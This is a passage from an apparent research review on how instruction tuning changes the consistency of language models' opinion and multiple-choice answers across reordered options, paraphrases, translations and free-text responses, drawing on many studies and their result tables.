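*POSIX* (2024), which proposes an index of prompt sensitivity, reports that tuned models were generally less sensitive than their base models when only the template of an MMLU question changed, with Mistral the one exception. The tuned models tended to be more sensitive than their base models to the other kinds of change tested, and this difference was larger on Alpaca's open-ended instructions than on MMLU.

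This pattern fits the two main findings well, since Kandlinger and colleagues changed the answer options and Moore and colleagues changed the question. General sensitivity to prompts isn't the same as unstable opinions, but the same base models could plausibly do worse in one experiment and better in the other.

*POSIX* also gives a clue about which part of training helps with format. The researchers fine-tuned the base versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B on FLAN, a large collection of language tasks written as instructions, with no preference training afterwards. These models were much less sensitive to changes of template than the developers' own chat versions, but the chat versions were less sensitive to most other changes. FLAN presents its tasks in many different templates, so the models may have learned to ignore the template. If so, stability under changes of format depends more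 on how varied the formats in the training data are than on tuning itself.

### The last option in the list

Experiments on tuned models alone can show how much instability is left, but not what tuning changed. *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses* (Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier, 2025) tested nine tuned models on 62 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. Each question appeared in its original form and with ten kinds of change. Some changes affected the answer options, such as reversing their order or removing "don't know", and others affected the question's text. Each model answered every version 25 times, which gave 167,400 answers in all.

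The researchers counted a model as fully robust on a question if its 25 answers to the changed version had exactly the same distribution as its 25 answers to the original. The table shows the share of questions that met this standard for five of the models.

| | Options reversed | "Don't know" removed | Middle option added or removed | Plea not to refuse added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50% | 73% | 60% | 82% |
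| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 69% | 76% | 55% | 74% |
| Mistral 7B | 68% | 81% | 53% | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8% | 39% | 27% | 35% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0% | 11% | 3% | 11% |

Rupprecht and colleagues conclude that larger models are generally more robust. This pattern is clear within the Llama family, but Mistral 7B was about as robust as Gemini 1.5 Pro, so size isn't the only factor.

The standard is also stricter than it sounds, and it favours models with concentrated answers. Suppose a model gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, and the change to the prompt has no effect. Two sets of 25 answers will still have identical counts only about 19% of the time. At 99% and 1%, they will match 64% of the time. The smallest models gave more varied answers even to an unchanged prompt, so some of their apparent fragility must be sampling noise. But noise can't explain why Llama 3.1 8B matched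 its original answers on 39% of questions when "don't know" was removed, but on only 8% when the options were in reverse order.

All nine models tended to favour the last option in the list. Reversing the order of the options, which moved the first one to the end, made eight of the models choose that option between 5% and 189% more often. Llama 3.1 8B chose it over 2,000% more often, though an increase that large also means that the model had seldom chosen the option when it came first.

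The "don't know" option makes this result harder to interpret. In the researchers' example, it comes last in the original list and first in the reversed one. On many topics, over 30% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses were either "don't know" or invalid. Some of its extra choices of the last option may therefore be responses that had previously been "don't know". That shift could itself be an effect of position, but it makes the size of the preference for any substantive answer hard to judge.

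The base models of Kandlinger and colleagues favoured early options and the tuned models of Rupprecht and colleagues favoured late ones, but the direction of order bias more likely depends on the prompt, the labels and the particular model than on tuning. Rupprecht and colleagues tested no base models, and the tuned models in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* still favoured A when it came first. The direction also varies in people, who tend to favour early options when they read a list and late ones when they hear it.

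### Longer scales and the middle option

Nearly all the models in the World Values Survey experiment became less robust as the scale got longer, and were less likely to reproduce their original answers on a ten-point scale than on a four-point one. This is partly because the test requires identical counts, and a longer scale offers more neighbouring answers to move to. A shift from 6 to 7 out of 10 fails the test just as a shift from 1 to 10 does.

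On a long scale of 11 options, every model except Llama 3.2 1B also chose the midpoint significantly more often than any other option. Reversing the options can't reveal this bias because the midpoint stays in the same place, so a model that always chose 6 out of 11 would look perfectly stable. Researchers have to remove the middle option to find out whether the model leans toward one side.

*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) re-examined a claim that GPT-4o values lives in some countries more than in others, which was based on forced choices between two outcomes. The researchers asked GPT-4o to compare lives in every pair of 11 countries, with each pair in both directions. GPT-4o favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no neutral option, but when they used a five-point scale that included "no preference", it chose that option in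 every comparison.

Khan and colleagues argue that such answers largely result from how the question is asked, and warn against treating them as evidence of deep-seated values. They are right that the answers don't establish such values, since a model that always declines to rank countries when it can may not hold a ranking. Still, something about the countries themselves probably affected the forced choices, because presenting each pair in both directions should cancel out a simple preference for the first country or the first option.

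One explanation is that the model has slight leanings that appear only when it can't choose a neutral answer. An almost indifferent person might do the same without being inconsistent. Adding a midpoint changes the answers a respondent can give, so it is a poor test of stability, though a good test of how strongly a model holds a view.

GPT-4o's complete neutrality on this question is not typical of models on contested issues. *Are LLMs ready for HARDCHOICES?* (Nikolaev, 2026) tested language models on a new set of questions about major, publicly debated issues. The models rarely claimed to be neutral and often gave incoherent answers. A neutral option can therefore make a model's answers more stable on some questions, but many models don't choose it on others.

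### When the layout matters more than the country

Khan and colleagues also compared the effect of layout with differences between human populations. They gave five tuned models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large) 180 questions from international opinion surveys. All the questions had four-point scales and answers from people in 15 countries. The researchers reversed the scale, so that 1 meant "very important" in one version and "not at all important" in the other. Separately, they changed whether the model had to reply with the number alone or with the text of the answer.

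They put every answer on a scale from 0 to 1 and found that the average shift was often larger than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114. Neighbouring options on a four-point scale are 0.33 apart, so a model that moved one step in the same direction on about a third of the questions would shift by 0.114 on average.

The true shifts may be larger still, because the researchers' formula multiplies each version's average by that version's share of the sample before subtracting. This halves the difference when the two versions have equal numbers of answers. But the researchers describe the result as a simple difference between averages, so it isn't clear which calculation they used.

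If reversing the scale moves a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries, anyone who uses a survey to decide which country's views the model resembles could reach a different conclusion depending on the direction of the scale. Ordinary sampling noise is an unlikely cause of the change in answers, because the researchers ran the models at a temperature of zero and averaged three runs.

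Changing the scale also affected the opinions that models revealed indirectly, but less. In a second experiment, GPT-4o rewrote job applicants' cover letters to reflect opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism, and the five models gave their preferences between the versions on scales with four, five or six points. The choice of scale had a statistically significant effect for five of the six pairs of values, but none of the effects exceeded 0.09. Changing the role in the prompt from hiring manager to job applicant or career coach had effects of up to 0.37. Khan and colleagues chose these roles because they thought the role shouldn't change a model's judgments, but it might reasonably do so.

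Moral questions have the same problem. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg re-examined earlier comparisons of models' moral judgments with people's and found that biases in how the options were presented had confounded the results. A model may appear to share or reject people's moral views partly because of which option the researchers listed first.

### Larger models and models that reason

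Not all tuned models are this fragile. Ceron and colleagues reversed the order of the two answer labels in their political questions and found the answers substantially reliable for every model except Llama 2 7B, whose results varied widely with the prompt template. Reliability generally rose with model size. Choosing between two stances is simpler than answering on a ten-point scale, which may be one reason the models did better here than on the World Values Survey.

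More recent models have improved further, at least on questions with correct answers. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on MMLU questions, ranging from Qwen3-1.7B to GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. They placed the correct answer at A for every question, then at B, C and D, and compared each model's accuracy across the four runs. The table gives the gap between each model's best and worst runs, in percentage points.

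| | Direct answer | Direct answer after five examples | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 |

Larger models generally had smaller gaps, but Qwen3-235B was more sensitive than Qwen3-32B when it answered directly. Solved examples made the smallest model far worse, and Li and colleagues suggest that the examples can be biased, for instance if some letters are the correct answer more often than others. This complicates comparisons between base and tuned models, since researchers often use solved examples to get base models to answer at all.

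The instruction "Let's think step by step" reduced the gap considerably for most of the models, but it worked less well outside English. With it, GPT-5.2 had a gap of 20.8 points in Chinese, and Qwen3-32B a gap of 29.5 points in Arabic. DeepSeek-V4's gap stayed below 3.5 points in all five languages tested.

They also tested thinking models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. The position of the correct answer had almost no effect on DeepSeek-V3.2 in its thinking mode. Developers teach models to reason like this in later stages of training, so some kinds of tuning may reduce order bias much more than the instruction tuning in older comparisons did.

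These results probably overstate how steady the same models would be on opinions. A model that can work out the right answer is likely to choose it wherever it appears, like the tuned model with the 95% preference in the earlier example, but opinion questions often have no right answer. Comparing accuracy can also miss changes in individual answers. If moving the correct answer from A to B turns ten of a model's right answers wrong and ten of its wrong answers right, its accuracy stays the same although 20 answers have changed.

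Reasoning can also change the opinion itself. When Khan and colleagues told the models to give their reasons before rating the cover letters, the ratings for long-term against short-term thinking shifted by 0.77, compared with an effect of 0.07 from changing the length of the scale. A model that reasons first may be less affected by the order of the options and still give a different answer from the one it would have given without reasoning.

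## Rewording the question and asking related ones

Tuning often makes answers steadier when only the options change, but a model may still answer differently when someone rewords the question or asks a related one. Three studies compared base and tuned models on reworded or related questions. Tuning generally made answers more consistent on factual questions and less consistent on questions about values. On politicians' social media posts, it raised consistency in one model and lowered it in two others, largely because the tuned models gave more neutral replies.

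### Paraphrased facts

Fierro, Li and Søgaard (2024), in *Does Instruction Tuning Make LLMs More Consistent?*, reasoned that because instruction data contain many differently worded requests for the same thing, training on them might teach a model to pay less attention to wording. They compared LLaMA-7B, a base model, with ten versions of it, each tuned on a different instruction dataset. A single project trained all ten in the same way, with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and no preference training.

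The researchers first looked at how the models represent sentences internally. A model turns a text into a long list of numbers, and the cosine similarity of two lists is close to 1 when they point in nearly the same direction. For each model, the researchers took the average similarity of paraphrases and subtracted the average similarity of sentences that differ in meaning. A large gap means that the model's representations depend more on meaning than on wording. On short factual phrases, the gap was 0.474 for the base model and between 0.513 and 0.629 for the tuned versions. The gap also grew for most versions on two sets of ordinary sentences. One exception was the version trained on conversations that users had shared from ChatGPT, whose gap on one of those sets fell from 0.140 to 0.108.

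The researchers then tested factual consistency by checking whether a model's top prediction stayed the same when a relation was reworded, for example from "X was born in Y" to "X is originally from Y". They used 38 relations, each with several phrasings. They also compared accuracy on MMLU's academic questions under three wordings of the instruction, and trained the models further on four classification tasks to see how paraphrases and negations affected the models.

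| | LLaMA-7B base | Ten tuned versions, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Facts: same answer across paraphrases | 81.9% | 80.5% to 84.8% |
| Facts: accuracy | 71.8% | 69.6% to 73.6% |
| MMLU: gap between best and worst instruction, in points | 1.6 | 0.2 to 1.1 |
| Classification: same answer after a paraphrase | 84.7% | 84.8% to 89.4% |
| Classification: answer changes after a negation, as it should | 42.3% | 42.8% to 51.9% |

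The gains are widespread but mostly small. On facts, Fierro and colleagues count a difference as significant only if it exceeds 1.4 points, the standard deviation of the base model's consistency across three prompts. Six of the ten tuned versions improved by more than that, the best by 2.9 points.

Two other matched pairs gave mixed results. Flan-T5-XL was more consistent on facts than its base model, at 80.1% against 75.5%, but the tuned Falcon-7B was less consistent than its base, at 72.2% against 76.2%. Falcon's accuracy on the same facts also fell, from 63.5% to 55.0%. The researchers suggest that their prompts may not have suited the tuned Falcon. But the base and tuned models received different prompts throughout, so the prompts could equally have contributed to the gains. A typical prompt for the base model began "Everyone knows that", while a tuned model was told to complete the sentence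 in as few words as possible.

To explain the gains, Fierro and colleagues drew on earlier research that divides the recall of a fact into three steps. Given the unfinished sentence "Marie Curie was born in", the model first builds up information about Curie as it processes her name. It then carries the relation, here birthplace, forward to the last word. Finally, its later layers pick out the information about Curie that fits the relation.

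The researchers found an improvement from tuning only in the first step. They took each model's internal state at the end of the subject's name, found the 50 tokens most strongly associated with it, and counted how many appeared in Wikipedia passages that mention the subject. The share was lower for the base model than for any tuned version. They found no evidence that tuning improved the representation of the relation. In the last step, the base model was already among the best. The tuned versions that picked out the final answer more reliably were also more consistent, with correlations of 0.65 to 0.92 across the middle layers.

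They conclude that tuned models retrieve more about the subject, which makes their answers more consistent unless tuning has also damaged the last step. This fits the measurements, but nobody altered one of the steps to see whether consistency changed.

This explanation depends on the model having an answer to retrieve. Curie's birthplace is Warsaw however the question is phrased, and the training text presumably says so many times. The question of whether euthanasia is acceptable has no such answer, and the training text surely contains arguments on both sides, so better recall wouldn't obviously make a model favor one side consistently. Tuning may still make models less sensitive to wording in general, as the results on ordinary sentences suggest, but Fierro and colleagues didn't ask for opinions.

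Paraphrasing can also change models' answers to questions that have a correct answer. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that models gave at least two different answers to 15% to 30% of benchmark questions when the wording varied. Some models were much more consistent, but they often had low accuracy, so consistency isn't necessarily a sign of knowledge.

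A model's probabilities can also shift without changing its preferred answer. *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025), which tested models on cause and effect, reports that paraphrases moved the probabilities of larger and instruction-tuned models more than those of other models. Qwen 7B was one of the models with large shifts, but it ranked the options in a similar order each time. Its rank correlation was above 0.73, while the average for the other models was below 0.2. Qwen could therefore rank very differently depending on whether scores are based on probabilities or choices.

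### Related questions about values

Moore and colleagues asked about values and scored probabilities. They had GPT-4 propose topics, write four or five yes/no questions on each, and reword every question several times. Including translations, there are more than 8,000 questions on over 300 topics. Without translations, there are 3,793 questions, including paraphrases, on 180 topics. The comparison with people used the 28 controversial U.S. topics. Two of the researchers read all the English paraphrases, and of the 657 questions on those 28 topics, they removed only three because the meaning had changed.

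The researchers labelled each answer as supporting or opposing its topic. For example, answering "yes" to "Do you support the concept of factory farming?" counts as opposing animal rights. They used their Jensen-Shannon score to measure how much a model's stance varied across the questions on one topic. The score is 0 if the stance never varies and about .46 at worst.

| Topic inconsistency | Llama 3 70B, base | Llama 3 70B, tuned | People |
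|---|---|---|---|
| Average | .12 | .19 | .29 |
| Most consistent topic | .07 | 0 | 0 |
| Least consistent topic | .20 | .45 | .44 |

The tuned model was about 60% more inconsistent than its base model on average, and its inconsistency varied much more between topics. It was close to 0 on women's rights and about .4 on euthanasia, compared with about .1 and .2 for the base model. People's inconsistency also varied between topics, as the tuned model's did. But only 84 people took this part of the survey, and each answered on a single topic, so there were only about three people per topic. The human average is therefore more trustworthy than the figure for any one topic.

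Moore and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuning data cause the unevenness, and speculate that safety training fails to carry over from some situations to others. They couldn't check because the developers hadn't released the data. The wording of the questions could also explain the unevenness.

### Saying yes to everything

The five questions on euthanasia ask whether it is morally acceptable, whether it should be legal, whether people should have the right to decide when and how they die, whether legalisation could lead to a slippery slope, and whether people could misuse it. Someone who favours legal euthanasia with strict safeguards could reasonably say yes to all five. The first three answers count as support, and the last two presumably count as opposition. A respondent certain of all five answers would score .44, which is almost the maximum and close to the tuned model's score.

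The opposite happens on women's rights, where "yes" counts as support on all four questions, so a model that said yes to everything would score 0. The questions ask whether sexual harassment is a significant issue, whether the law should protect women from discrimination at work, whether women should receive equal pay, and whether a woman has a right to make decisions about her reproductive health. The researchers had deleted a fifth, which asked whether women's rights are adequately protected in the respondent's country.

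This matters beyond two topics because the paper reports that models lean towards "yes". Among the English questions about the United States, "yes" means support in 65% of questions on controversial topics and 94% of questions on uncontroversial ones, such as national parks. A habit of agreeing would therefore make models look more consistent on uncontroversial topics, and the paper did find them more consistent there. The tuned Llama 3 was more than twice as consistent on uncontroversial topics as on controversial ones.

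The researchers checked whether a habit of agreeing could explain the models' consistency. When they kept only questions on which "yes" means support, overall consistency changed little. Such a habit also can't explain why models were so consistent on income inequality, where a coherent set of answers includes a "no" to whether the current level is acceptable. So tuned models seem to take a coherent side on some topics. Their high score on euthanasia is much weaker evidence of incoherence, since it could come from a coherent view with reservations.

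In an earlier version of the paper, Moore and colleagues conceded that topic inconsistency "may not be a reasonable measure" if the questions within a topic aren't similar enough. They omit that sentence from the current version but still expect less consistency across a topic than across paraphrases. In Stanford HAI's *Can AI Hold Consistent Values?*, Moore said, "Often, we don't want perfect consistency," and proposed training models to represent a range of views.

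### Were the base models undecided?

Undecided models do well on the Jensen-Shannon score, so the base models' advantage might reflect a lack of opinions. We could test this by looking at how they divided their probability between the two answers, but the paper doesn't report it. An appendix chart shows that the models put most of their probability on the option letters, which confirms that they were answering the question but doesn't show how strongly they preferred one answer.

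The topic scores are a partial test of how certain each model was. A respondent who is certain of every answer can get only a few scores on a topic with five questions: 0 if all the answers are on the same side, .27 if one is on the other side and .44 if two are. With four questions, the possible scores are 0, .33 and .46. The base version of Llama 3 scored between .07 and .20 on every topic, so it can't have been nearly certain of its answers throughout, unless it also contradicted itself on different wordings of the same question. The tuned version's scores ranged from 0 to .45, as one would expect from a decisive respondent. People, who could answer only yes or no, had a similar range.

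It is harder to tell how undecided the base model was, because very different answers can produce its average score of .12. A model gets that score if it gives support a probability of 67% on one question and 33% on another, but also if it gives support 95% and 71%. The first model has hardly any opinion, while the second supports the topic both times.

Other research makes the first description more likely. Haller and colleagues found that the base version of the closely related Llama 3.1 70B gave "yes" an average probability of 55% and rarely moved far from it, and *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* found that base models' adjusted answers were close to an even split. Those experiments used other questions and prompts, so we can only infer that the models Moore and colleagues tested were indifferent. The inference is a good one, though, and indifference would also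 explain why the base model's scores varied so little from topic to topic.

A habit of choosing option A is a less likely explanation, because Moore and colleagues shuffled the answers. A model that always chose A would have answered yes to some questions and no to others, and scored badly. They also report that their larger models showed no order bias.

### Paraphrases of the same question

Base models were also generally more consistent than tuned models across paraphrases, but the gap was smaller than for related questions, and with Llama 3 70B the tuned version was more consistent. The paper's text describes the tuned Llama 3 as "33% *less* paraphrase consistent" than its base model, but contrasts it with all the other tuned models, which it calls more inconsistent. This makes sense only if the tuned Llama 3 was about 33% less *inconsistent*, and the caption of the relevant chart confirms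 that this model was the exception. The earlier version of the paper used "consistent" for "inconsistent" throughout the passage, and the revision seems to have missed one instance.

The exception is more impressive than it looks, because the measure favours undecided models. A model that is certain of its answer each time scores .27 if it reverses that answer on just one of five wordings. The tuned Llama 3 was decisive enough to reach .45 on some topics, so it must have rarely reversed its answers on paraphrases to score better than its base model there. It apparently kept its answer when a question was reworded but answered different questions on the same topic differently. A person with definite views would do the same, but the topic score would count those differences between questions as inconsistency.

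Some paraphrases are looser than others, which may account for part of the remaining inconsistency. For censorship, which is among the least consistent topics, one version of the question asks whether national security can justify it, and another asks whether governments should be allowed to use it. A respondent could think censorship is justifiable in an extreme case and still not want governments to have that power.

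How consistently a tuned model answers a repeated question doesn't reliably predict how it will respond to a paraphrase. In the open-ended survey tasks in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, paraphrases raised the entropy of Qwen2.5 7B's answers about the country's top policy priority from 2.08 with a fixed prompt to 4.15, roughly the difference between 8 equally likely answers and 63. Qwen had looked steadier only because the wording was fixed. Llama 3.1 8B, whose answers were already much more varied, changed less, from 4.09 to 4.86. On the country's most important problem, Llama's answers became slightly less varied with paraphrases.

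### Translations

Translating a question changes its wording but shouldn't change the answer. Moore and colleagues asked questions about the United States in English, Chinese, German and Japanese, and found the larger models relatively consistent between languages. The models were usually most consistent when answering in English, including Yi, which a Chinese company developed. Llama 2 changed its answers most between languages, which is unsurprising because its developer intended it only for English. In discussing these results, Moore and colleagues don't say whether base or tuned models were more consistent.

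Differences in meaning between the paraphrases may cause some of the variation outside English. When the researchers showed people fluent in German, Chinese or Japanese a set of paraphrases in that language, these readers judged all the versions to mean the same thing in only 69% of cases.

In *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025) instead used 239 professionally written statements from European voting-advice questionnaires, in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. They started with 15 tuned models and kept the six that passed at least half of the tests for stability under rewording. Those six expressed much the same political opinions in every language. The clearest exception was environmental protection, which they supported more in German, Spanish and Italian than in English.

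Similar answers in two languages could be a coincidence, so the researchers trained two models further with DPO, using English party manifestos to push them to the left or to the right. The models' opinions moved by almost the same amount in all five languages. Preference training in one language can therefore shift a model's opinions in others, at least among Western European languages. The experiment included no base models, so it can't show whether the original instruction tuning had made the opinions more alike across languages. Weeber and colleagues also point out that this kind of stability has a drawback, because public opinion differs between countries and the models' answers don't reflect those differences.

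Evidence about a model's overall leaning is easier to find than evidence about its individual answers. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (Chen, Burakowski and colleagues, 2026) had models vote on more than 15,000 Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parliamentary motions. The models tended to agree with left-wing and centrist parties, and still did when the researchers paraphrased the prompt. However, an average over thousands of votes could hide many changes in individual votes.

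### Politicians' posts and neutral replies

Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Side Are You On?*, tested models on 4,600 posts from X by about 200 politicians in 23 countries, half from ruling blocs and half from the opposition. They translated the posts into English where necessary, then asked each model to identify a post's stance and label its own view of that stance as support, oppose, neutral or not sure. They worded the instruction in five ways, asking whether the model was aligned with the stance, favoured it, found it compatible with its usual responses, agreed with it or supported it.

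They tested three matched pairs in this way and measured how well the labels agreed across the five versions. Each cell in the table gives the base model's figure, then the tuned model's.

| Base → tuned | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, all replies | 56.9% → 61.7% | 60.8% → 49.5% | 56.5% → 54.2% |
| Agreement without "neutral" and "not sure" | 70.1% → 73.9% | 67.8% → 68.2% | 63.0% → 70.3% |
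| Neutral replies | 0% → 11.4% | 3.1% → 22.1% | 5.1% → 16.2% |

With all replies included, tuning made Llama more consistent, Qwen slightly less so and Gemma much less so. Without the replies that took no side, Gemma's loss disappeared and Qwen's became a gain of 7.3 points. The tuned models' extra inconsistencies therefore mostly came from replying neutrally to one version of the instruction and taking a side in response to another. Switches between support and opposition became rarer in Llama and Qwen and stayed about as common in Gemma.

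Some of the fall in overall agreement may occur because a model's replies can differ in more ways when it regularly uses a third label. Suppose agreement is the share of pairs of replies that match. If a model labeled posts at random, giving neutral replies as often as Gemma does and splitting the rest evenly between support and opposition, two replies would match 47% of the time at the base model's rate of neutral replies and 35% at the tuned model's. That 12-point drop is about as large as the one Osman and colleagues measured.

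Excluding replies can also distort the result in the other direction. The paper doesn't define its agreement figure, which might instead be the share of posts on which all the replies match. If each reply independently had a 90% chance of being "support" and a 10% chance of being "oppose", all the replies would match 59% of the time with five replies and 66% of the time with four. Dropping neutral replies could then make a tuned model look more consistent only because fewer replies were left to compare.

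Someone worried that a chatbot will endorse a policy one day and condemn it the next needs the second figure. The first is more relevant to a researcher trying to record a model's position, for whom a change from support to neutral is a different result.

Osman and colleagues found that few neutral stances stayed the same across their prompting methods. A model that always declined to take sides would be perfectly stable, but the tuned models seem to have learned to be neutral only sometimes, depending partly on the wording of the instruction. Osman and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to make models politically neutral may be responsible for the increase.

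The posts also make neutral answers likely. One reads, "A Britain that is better off. That's the change Labour offers." A model chose "neutral" because the post was a general promise with no policy details, which is reasonable. It is hard to say whether a vague slogan counts as a stance, so a small change in the instruction could easily change the model's answer.

The five instructions also aren't strict paraphrases. A model trained to avoid politics might agree with a viewpoint and still report, accurately, that endorsing it isn't compatible with its usual responses. Only the instruction about compatibility told models not to refuse because a statement was political and not to judge whether it was true. Some of the disagreement in the table is therefore reasonable, for both base and tuned models. All five instructions also required a fixed data format with a written reason, which probably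 suited the tuned models better.

With only one pair from each family, it is hard to know how far these effects generalise. Agreement was 64.2% for the tuned Gemma model with 4 billion parameters and 49.9% for the one with 12 billion. For Qwen2.5, it was 70.8% with 7 billion and 54.5% with 14 billion. These differences between model sizes are larger than any effect of tuning on agreement in the table, so a study of the smaller Gemma and Qwen models might have reached a different conclusion.

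### Why the comparisons disagree

The three studies differ in what counts as a good answer. Fierro and colleagues asked for facts, so a model could become more consistent by retrieving them more reliably. In Moore and colleagues' topic test, a model could score well by having no strong view and lose points for distinguishing a moral question from a practical one. Osman and colleagues let models decline to take a side, which the tuned models did more often.

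In the Llama 3 family, the effect of tuning differed between studies. Tuning made Llama 3 70B more consistent across Moore and colleagues' paraphrases, and Llama 3.1 8B more consistent across Osman and colleagues' instructions. But across Haller and colleagues' paraphrases, the answers of the tuned Llama 3.1 8B and 70B varied several times as much as those of their base models, although the 70B base model hardly responded to any change in its prompt. In the other two studies, the family's tuned models reversed their answers less often when the same question was reworded.

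In other families, however, tuned models were less consistent than their base models. This was true of Llama 2 and Yi across paraphrases, and of Falcon on facts. Differences in training data may partly explain this. Fierro and colleagues compared ten tuned versions of one base model that differed only in their instruction data, and the effect of tuning on factual consistency ranged from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 2.9. The loss came from training on conversations written by volunteers, and the largest gain from instructions that another language model had generated.

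## Answers in the model's own words

Most of the experiments so far had models choose from a list of options, but people who ask a chatbot about abortion or taxes seldom supply one. Tuned models' written answers differ from their multiple-choice answers for two reasons. Researchers often read the probabilities of the option letters instead of the answer the model goes on to write, and the list of options can itself change the answer. It is much less clear whether tuning makes written answers more consistent, because few researchers have tested base models' written answers.

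### The most probable letter and the written answer

The probabilities of the option letters describe a model's answer only if the model would start its reply with one of those letters, and a tuned model may start with a pleasantry instead. Suppose it gives "Sure" a probability of 0.90, C 0.03, and A and B 0.01 each. Rescaling the letter probabilities to sum to 1 gives C 60%, but that figure covers only the 5% of cases in which the model would start with a letter. After "Sure", it might choose A.

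*My Answer is C* measured how often a model's most probable answer letter differs from the option named in its text. The researchers asked six tuned models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families 414 OpinionQA questions about public issues, each with the options in ten orders. For Llama 2 7B, the two answers differed 66.2% of the time. The rate fell to 13.3% for the 70B version and was generally lower for the Mistral models.

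Refusals cause much of the mismatch, though far from all of it. Llama 2 7B declined to answer 51.4% of the questions, while the 70B version declined fewer than 10%. Asking for a single letter reduced the mismatch in most models. Showing the required format with a dummy question that ended in "Answer: C" increased it in five of the six. With that example, C was Llama 2 70B's most probable letter about 85% of the time, but its written answers were spread more evenly. Under a strict instruction without the example, C was the most probable letter 32% of the time.

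The table shows the entropy of each model's answers across the ten option orders, so lower figures mean more consistent answers.

| Most probable letter / written answer | Asked to select an option | Asked to start with a single letter |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1.19 / 0.41 | 0.85 / 0.44 |
| Llama 2 13B | 1.14 / 0.43 | 0.73 / 0.44 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.62 / 0.43 | 0.54 / 0.52 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 0.81 / 0.79 | 0.84 / 0.84 |
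| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 0.74 / 0.58 | 0.73 / 0.63 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.52 / 0.68 | 0.52 / 0.63 |

Written answers were at least as consistent as letters in every model except Mixtral. But refusals count as answers here, and a model that refuses a question in all ten orders gets an entropy of 0 on it, the best possible score. If Llama 2 7B refused half of the questions this way, its written answers to the rest would have an average entropy of about 0.8 in the first column, still well below the 1.19 for letters. In the second column, the average would be nearly 0.9, slightly worse than the 0.85 for letters. Refusals could explain the whole advantage of written answers under the stricter instruction, but probably not under the looser one.

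In *Look at the Text*, some of the same researchers (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) then tested other kinds of change. They gave four tuned models MMLU's academic questions with typos, swapped letters, swapped words or reordered options. For the first three changes, they made four versions of each question, ran each version with five option orders and kept the majority answer, which largely removed the effect of option order. With four options, the highest possible entropy on their scale is 2.

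| Most probable letter / written answer | Mismatch between the two | Entropy with typos | Entropy with reordered options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 0.32 / 0.34 | 0.52 / 0.52 |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 0.53 / 0.33 | 0.96 / 0.62 |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 0.63 / 0.40 | 1.04 / 0.68 |
| Gemma 7B | 56.8% | 0.60 / 0.40 | 0.87 / 0.56 |

Written answers were clearly more consistent than letters in the three models with high mismatch rates. The two were about equally consistent in Mistral, which usually began with a letter as instructed. Gemma often began with "Answer:" and Llama 2 with a space, so the researchers read the probabilities at a later token for those models, which helped only slightly.

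Accuracy probably accounts for part of the difference. Gemma's written answers were correct 50.8% of the time, but its most probable letter was correct only 30.2% of the time, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Letters this inaccurate are likely to change when the order of the options changes. This test used factual questions, so, as with other such tests, the gains may not fully carry over to opinions.

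### What this means for studies of option probabilities

Judging a tuned model only by the probabilities it gives to the option letters can make its opinions look less stable than they are in its written answers. This error should affect base models less, because they haven't learned to open with a pleasantry or a refusal, and researchers usually end a base model's prompt where a letter should follow. A comparison based on option probabilities can therefore understate the tuned model's stability relative to the base model's.

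This probably doesn't explain why Moore and colleagues found base models more consistent, because their models actually generated the letters. It is a bigger concern for the A-bias figures in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*.

However, written answers aren't always the better choice. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight ways of getting closed-ended answers from ten open-weight models on four surveys of political attitudes. The methods gave significantly different results, and those that restricted what the model could generate matched real respondents best overall. Letting the models reason first didn't consistently help. The study measured how well models predicted people's answers, so a method that did well won't necessarily give the most stable answers.

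The models in both mismatch studies date from 2023 and early 2024. Larger Llama 2 models had fewer mismatches, and current models may well have even fewer. But a thinking model's first token is part of its reasoning, so it reveals very little about the model's choice.

### Removing the options

A list of options limits what a model can write, even when researchers read the text. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow* removed these limits one at a time. It used the Political Compass Test, a popular online questionnaire with 62 propositions, such as "all authority should be questioned". Respondents choose one of four answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. Ten of 12 earlier studies that gave this test to language models used prompts intended to force a choice.

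The researchers first left out any such instruction. Of the ten tuned models they tested, Zephyr and three of the four GPT versions never gave a valid answer, and the fourth GPT version gave one. Llama 2 7B gave a valid answer to 6.5% of the propositions, and Mistral 7B v0.1 had the highest rate, at 75.8%. In a sample of 100 invalid responses, 95% stressed that the model could not hold opinions, 63% gave arguments for both sides, 22% gave arguments for one side, and only 6% were outright refusals.

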